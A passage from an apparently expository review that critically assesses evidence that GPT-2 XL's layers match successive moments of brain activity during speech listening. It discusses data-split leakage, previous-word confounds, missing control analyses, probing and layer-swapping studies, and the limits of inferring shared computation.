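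Even with proper splits, simple information accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained in every dataset. This information was the position of a word or sentence in the text and the rate of words, with GloVe added for the passages. Position and word rate alone accounted for nearly everything an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. Once the team left out static embeddings, models that predicted the next word better no longer matched the brain better. Yang and colleagues likewise found that surprisal did not reproduce the way scores change from layer to layer in their fMRI recordings in three languages.

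The choice of split can reverse the ranking of layers, which is the most worrying result for a study that compares them. The early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with random splits of the passages, but the middle layers scored highest when the team held out whole passages. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the team combined the words of a sentence. The stories showed a reversal for two of three methods. In the electrode recordings, the two sets of scores were fairly similar, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.61.

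Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, confirmed that random splits inflate scores in two other sets of fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Hadidi and colleagues stress that most studies avoid this mistake. Among 28 studies of other datasets, they found that only the one by Mischler's team used random splits. This casts some doubt on the order in space, because Mischler's recordings are the best evidence for it. Hadidi's team did not reanalyse those recordings, so it is unknown how much the random splits affected the results.

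In 2022, Goldstein's team assigned words to the training and test sets at random. For the layer study, they say only that they used ten "non-overlapping subsets", which could mean random words or continuous stretches of the story. The 1,709 predicted words come about once a second on average, so if the subsets were random, most test words would have close neighbours in the training data.

But slow drift should raise the scores at every lag, and the layers' curves were near zero two seconds before a word, so drift is unlikely to have created the peaks. It could still have changed their relative heights, so it is more likely to have affected the finding that layer 22 fits the IFG best than the order of the peaks.

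### What this means for the order of the layers

Dependencies within the stimulus are a more serious problem for the order of the layers. From early to late, the layers shift from representing the previous word to representing the next one, and the words are heard in that same order in the podcast.

Consider "monkey in", using the timings from the transcript. "Monkey" lasts from 300 to 20 milliseconds before the start of "in", and "in" lasts from 0 to 60 milliseconds after it. The early layers for "in" mostly describe "monkey", so they should predict the sound best around the middle of "monkey", at −160 milliseconds. If the late layers forecast "in" correctly, they should predict the sound best around +30. A patch of cortex that merely repeated the sound 200 milliseconds later would have peaks that moved from

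−160 + 200 = 40 milliseconds to 30 + 200 = 230 milliseconds

with increasing depth. The deeper layers would peak later, but this patch would have no stages of processing at all.

The peaks before a word begins are the part of the finding most open to challenge. In the temporal pole, the earliest layer peaked 100 milliseconds before the word began. This peak could occur without anticipation, because an embedding made from the previous word should match the brain's response to that word. Some of the activity may also have come after the new word began. The averaging window at that lag ends exactly when the word begins, and in 2022 the team estimated that its filtering lets in up to 93 milliseconds of later signal.

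The clear order for predicted words is also open to question, because the shift from the previous word to the next should be cleanest where the late layers predicted the next word correctly.

Early layers peaked later before surprising words, which seemed to count against a simple shift between words. That evidence is also a little weaker now. Schönmann's team found that 52% of the words before predictable words in the podcast were content words, such as nouns and verbs, compared with 45% before unpredictable ones. Content words tend to be longer, which could move the peaks. Still, a gap of seven percentage points seems too small to explain a delay of around 300 milliseconds.

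The properties of the speech still don't easily explain the differences between regions, because every region received the same speech. In the temporal pole, the first and last layers' peaks are 500 milliseconds apart. That is about twice the typical interval between the starts of words, which *Reassessing prediction in the brain* gives as 230 to 240 milliseconds. Pauses raise the average interval to 360 milliseconds, which made the spread seem smaller at first.

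The mSTG shows no clear order for predicted words, which supports the same conclusion because this region is the closest thing to a passive control in the brain recordings. However, it responds to much more than the nine numbers Schönmann uses to describe the sound.

### The missing control

No published study appears to have run the lag-layer analysis on a passive control system. Schönmann's team used only one layer of each language model, the eighth of the small GPT-2 for the MEG recordings and the last of GPT-2 XL for the podcast. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* also used only the eighth layer of the small GPT-2. Neither study could show whether the peaks move with layer depth.

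The analysis would be cheap, and Schönmann's code is public, like the podcast materials. With the nine numbers for the sound in place of the 93 electrodes, it needs

48 layers × 161 lags × 9 numbers = 69,552 scores

or about a tenth as many as the original. The embeddings would have to come from the position before each word, as in the layer study, and the predicted and not predicted words would need separate analyses.

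Static embeddings of the words being spoken would be a useful second stand-in for the brain, since the IFG responds to words more than to sound. Researchers could also delay the embeddings by 300 milliseconds and blur them to imitate a slow response. If either system gave a lag-layer correlation near 0.9, the high correlations in the brain would not be evidence of matching stages. Researchers would then have to show that the brain's peaks spread further apart than the control's, or in a different pattern. If the control's peaks stayed close together, the previous-word explanation would be much less plausible.

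The interpolation test needs the same check. If GPT-2 XL's real layers also gave a more orderly sequence than the blends when the test was run on the sound, the test would be measuring how the model moves from one word to the next, and its result would not be evidence of anything specific to the brain.

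## What changes from layer to layer inside a model

The comparison with the brain assumes that a model's layers do different things in a particular order. If they didn't, matching them to successive moments of brain activity would reveal nothing about stages of processing. Researchers can check this assumption by studying the models alone.

### Grammar before meaning, on average

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify eight kinds of linguistic information from BERT's embeddings. They started with the input embeddings, added one layer at a time, and recorded how much each layer improved the probe's score. The average depth of these improvements is a task's expected layer:

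expected layer = Σ n · Δ(n) / Σ Δ(n)

where Δ(n) is the improvement from adding layer n. In a 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran separate programs for such tasks in much the same order, which is the "pipeline" of the title.

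Individual sentences can depart from this order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. The label changed to a sports team in deeper layers, once it was clear that Toronto was what someone had "smoked".

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, got the same results but disputed what they meant. The tasks differ in context length, the stretch of text a model has to process to give the right answer. At every context length they compared, the expected layer for dependencies was lower than the one for names of people and places. But with long dependencies and short names, the order reversed. By choosing examples of different lengths, one could rank seven tasks in 196 different ways. (Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so the layers still rule out most of them.)

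The apparent progression from grammar to meaning may therefore be partly a progression from short-range to long-range context. Goldstein and colleagues cite this result and doubt that each layer handles one fixed class of linguistic features. BERT also showed no reliable order in time in the MEG recordings, so having layers in the classical order isn't enough for them to match successive moments in the brain.

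Recent work describes the change across layers as gradual. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on what transformers learn about syntax. Among the 56 probing studies that reported a location, most found syntax easiest to read from the middle layers, though usually not only there. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) only partly confirmed that syntax comes before meaning in large models. Probes show that an embedding contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to intervene in the model, and Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of the studies did so.

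### Removing and swapping layers

A transformer's layers add their results to a running total, so researchers can delete a layer by leaving out its contribution. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 models, including GPT-2 XL, and four Pythia models. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They report that the altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy on a million tokens of text.

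The first layer was an exception. The models predicted very poorly without it, probably because it works as an extension of the input embedding. In the middle of the model, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), researchers repeatedly removed whichever of Mamba's layers mattered least, and could take out about half of them with little effect on the one task they tested.

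If swapping layers 20 and 21 leaves most of the predictions unchanged, the model doesn't depend much on which of them comes first. So the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL don't each depend on the exact result of the layer before. The layers may still need to be in roughly the same order, since these experiments don't show what would happen if layers 5 and 40 were swapped.

Lad and colleagues propose that a model's layers form four overlapping stages. The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next build up features of the text. From about the halfway point, the layers convert those features into candidates for the next word, and the last few refine the choice. This hypothesis describes averages over many tokens. But if the model has roughly four stages, a high correlation across 48 layers makes its match with the brain look more detailed than it is.

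Lad and colleagues also found that feedforward contributions grew with depth in 11 models and were largest near the end. This makes it more likely that most of the blends in Goldstein's interpolation test resembled the last layer.

### How a guess becomes the next word

In the study of reading behaviour, Kuribayashi's team read forecasts from inner layers by applying the model's final output step there. The embeddings at that depth may not be in a form the output step can handle, so the "tuned lens" first applies a correction learned separately for each layer:

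prediction at layer n = output step(Aₙ h(n) + bₙ)

where Aₙ is a table of weights and bₙ a list of numbers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used this lens on four models, including GPT-2 XL and a version of Llama 2, while the models continued passages from Wikipedia.

The early predictions were mostly common words. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the final layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses. With almost no context, a word like "the" or "of" is the safest guess. To check whether the lens itself favoured common words, the team trained a version that learned from the most common token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early guesses.

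The layer at which a model's final prediction first becomes its top-ranked candidate depends on the type of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

Gupta and colleagues also took the embedding from a model that was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late one. The middle of the model therefore contains a real transition, which this experiment detects without a probe.

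*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024), which Goldstein co-authored, examined what GPT-2 XL does after its top guess stops changing. The second-ranked word tends to become fixed next, then the third, and so on. In one example, the model predicts "artist" at two points in the same text, but the guess becomes fixed at layer 25 in the first case and at layer 40 in the second. At layer 30, the model has therefore already fixed its top guess in the first case but is still working towards it in the second. Goldstein and colleagues cite this as evidence that a layer's function depends on the input.

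A similar order appeared in an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights, at least for the first four ranks, so an orderly sequence across layers can arise without any learning about language. This may happen because the top word tends to lead the second by more than the second leads the third, which makes small additions less likely to displace it.

The podcast analysis fits one encoding model per layer to all 1,709 predicted words, although GPT-2 XL reaches its final guess at different layers for different words. Researchers could help test the previous-word explanation by sorting the words by the layer at which the model's guess becomes fixed. If the peaks move because a forecast replaces the previous word, they should move at shallower layers for words with early guesses. If the peaks follow depth for some other reason, the sorting should make little difference.

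### Meaning first, prediction second

Several studies divide a model's layers into two phases. In the first, the model builds up a description of the text so far. In the second, it turns that description into probabilities for the next word and loses information that doesn't help with the prediction. A listener needs the description but has no obvious need to rank the whole vocabulary, so brain activity should match the middle layers best, as it usually does.

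The evidence rests on a measure called intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe how a set of embeddings varies. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found that this measure peaked towards the middle of five models. They describe the embeddings there as the first full linguistic abstraction of the input. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), one model's fit with the brain was highest at layer 17, the same layer where its next-word predictions began to improve sharply. In the Pythia models, the change to faster improvement was more gradual.

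Cheng and colleagues (2026) used fMRI and the public podcast recordings to compare the two phases as explanations of brain fit. For each layer, they measured the intrinsic dimension on 10,000 short passages and calculated how well the layer predicts the next word, then entered both measures into one regression. When intrinsic dimension rose by one standard deviation, the fit with fMRI rose by 0.63 standard deviations, while next-word prediction had no effect. For the electrodes, the effect of intrinsic dimension was about four times as large as that of prediction (0.97 against 0.26).

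Two curves that both rise and then fall will correlate even if they are unrelated, so the further checks matter. During Pythia-6.9B's training, its intrinsic dimension and its fit with the brain grew together, and their peaks ended up at layers 12 and 13. The architecture didn't change, so it can't explain the match by itself. Random features with a high intrinsic dimension predicted fMRI poorly, with correlations levelling off around 0.04, while the best layers of real models exceeded 0.1. High dimension therefore seems to be a by-product of rich content rather than the cause of the fit. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't show what that content is.

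An earlier paper, *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019), similarly found that when models had more than 15 words of context, their middle layers fit brain recordings best, as one would expect if those layers' advantage comes from combining words.

The two-phase account explains how well each layer fits brain activity, but not when the fit is best. It also makes the second half of the podcast result harder to interpret. Layer 22 fitted the IFG best, so most of the layers after it would belong to the prediction phase. Their embeddings predict each word from the text before it, but they match brain activity best after the word has begun, often by several hundred milliseconds. By then, the patient has heard some or all of the word and no longer needs to predict it. The late layers and the brain may both contain information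 about "monkey", even though the model predicted the word from earlier text and the patient heard it.

### From the same order to the same computation

Goldstein and colleagues present their results as evidence of "shared computational principles" in brains and language models. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Deeper layers best predict activity in language areas at later moments.
2. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so depth is the order of the model's computation.
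3. If the contents of two systems change in the same order, the systems carry out the same kind of computation.
4. Therefore, the brain and the model carry out the same kind of computation.

The first premise has good support outside the mSTG, although the cause of the order is disputed. The second is true of the architecture, even if neighbouring layers can often be swapped. The third is the weakest, because an encoding model compares contents, and different operations can produce the same contents. Any system that starts with a word and gradually adds context will go through roughly the same sequence, if only because it has to identify the word before relating it to the rest of the sentence.

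Suppose "layer" k of a very simple system is the average of the static embeddings of the last k words. The system has no attention and makes no predictions. If the brain responded to each word separately, the system's deeper layers should tend to peak earlier, because they contain more of the older words. If they peaked later, that would be good evidence that the brain adds context over time, but not that it understands speech by averaging words.

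How much the order should change our minds depends on how often unrelated systems would show it too:

new odds = old odds × P(order | same computation) / P(order | different computation)

As an invented example, if the first probability were 0.95 and the second 0.8, finding the order would multiply the odds of a shared computation by only about 1.2. If the second were 0.05, it would multiply them by 19. The interpolation test was meant to show that a simpler system does worse, but it covered only one kind of simple system.

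The "Platonic representation hypothesis" offers a rival explanation for why capable models resemble brains. It holds that models converge on similar representations as they improve because they learn about the same world. If brains converge on these representations too, the similarity comes from what both systems represent, and their methods could still differ. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in light of this hypothesis in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. Zhang and colleagues also argue that good predictions show only that a model captures features relevant to human language, and that claims about mechanism also need behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence. The podcast study provides evidence about timing, but it did not intervene in the brain or the model.

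One can defend the argument by taking "the same kind of computation" to mean only that both systems add context to words through a series of nonlinear steps. The third premise then becomes much more plausible, but the conclusion would also apply to many systems that work quite differently from a transformer.

### Parallel layers and recurrent circuits

Goldstein and colleagues themselves name large differences between the two systems. A transformer can process hundreds or thousands of words in parallel. All of them go through layer 1, then all go through layer 2, and so on. A listener gets the words one at a time, and the sequence that the team found unfolds over time within a single area. They suggest that a recurrent network may be a better model of such an area. The two designs can be written as

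transformer: h(n, w) = Fₙ[h(n−1, 1), …, h(n−1, w)]

recurrent network: s(t) = F[s(t−1), input(t)]

In the transformer, a word's embedding at layer n depends on the previous layer's embeddings of that word and all earlier words. Each layer has its own function Fₙ. The recurrent network has one state and applies the same function F at every moment. If all the Fₙ were identical and no new words arrived, 48 layers would be equivalent to running one circuit 48 times. In that sense, a stack of layers can correspond to a single patch of cortex over time.

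The sequence in the temporal pole lasted long enough for one or two more words to begin, so the same tissue would have to work on two or three words at once. A transformer avoids this problem because each word has its own embeddings.

Information in GPT-2 XL moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 3 gets information about earlier words only from layer 2, so nothing that layer 40 computed for "one" can affect the early layers for "monkey". A recurrent network keeps its results in a state that can affect how it processes the next word from the start. A listener's understanding of the first half of a sentence may likewise affect how they hear the next word, from its first sound onward. If so, early brain activity could contain more context than any early layer of a transformer.

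Goldstein and colleagues think a stack of recurrent networks might fit the brain best, with one network for each area and slower sequences higher up. They mention universal transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, and reservoir computing, in which the recurrent connections stay fixed and only the output is trained. They also cite work that describes ordinary transformers as a kind of recurrent network, so transformers and recurrent networks may differ less than one would expect from their equations. A direct test would compare a recurrent network's successive internal states with brain activity at successive moments.

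### Learning from text and learning from people

The other major difference is how the two systems learn. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that a model's training text would take hundreds or thousands of years to listen to. Children hear far less, and they learn by seeing, acting and dealing with other people.

The amount of training text may matter less than it seems. In one study that López-Cardona and colleagues review, models trained on 100 million words matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. At the podcast's pace of about 10,000 words an hour, hearing 100 million words would take 10,000 hours, or three hours a day for about nine years, which fits within a childhood. But the study used fMRI, so it doesn't show whether the layers of such models would also peak in order after each word.
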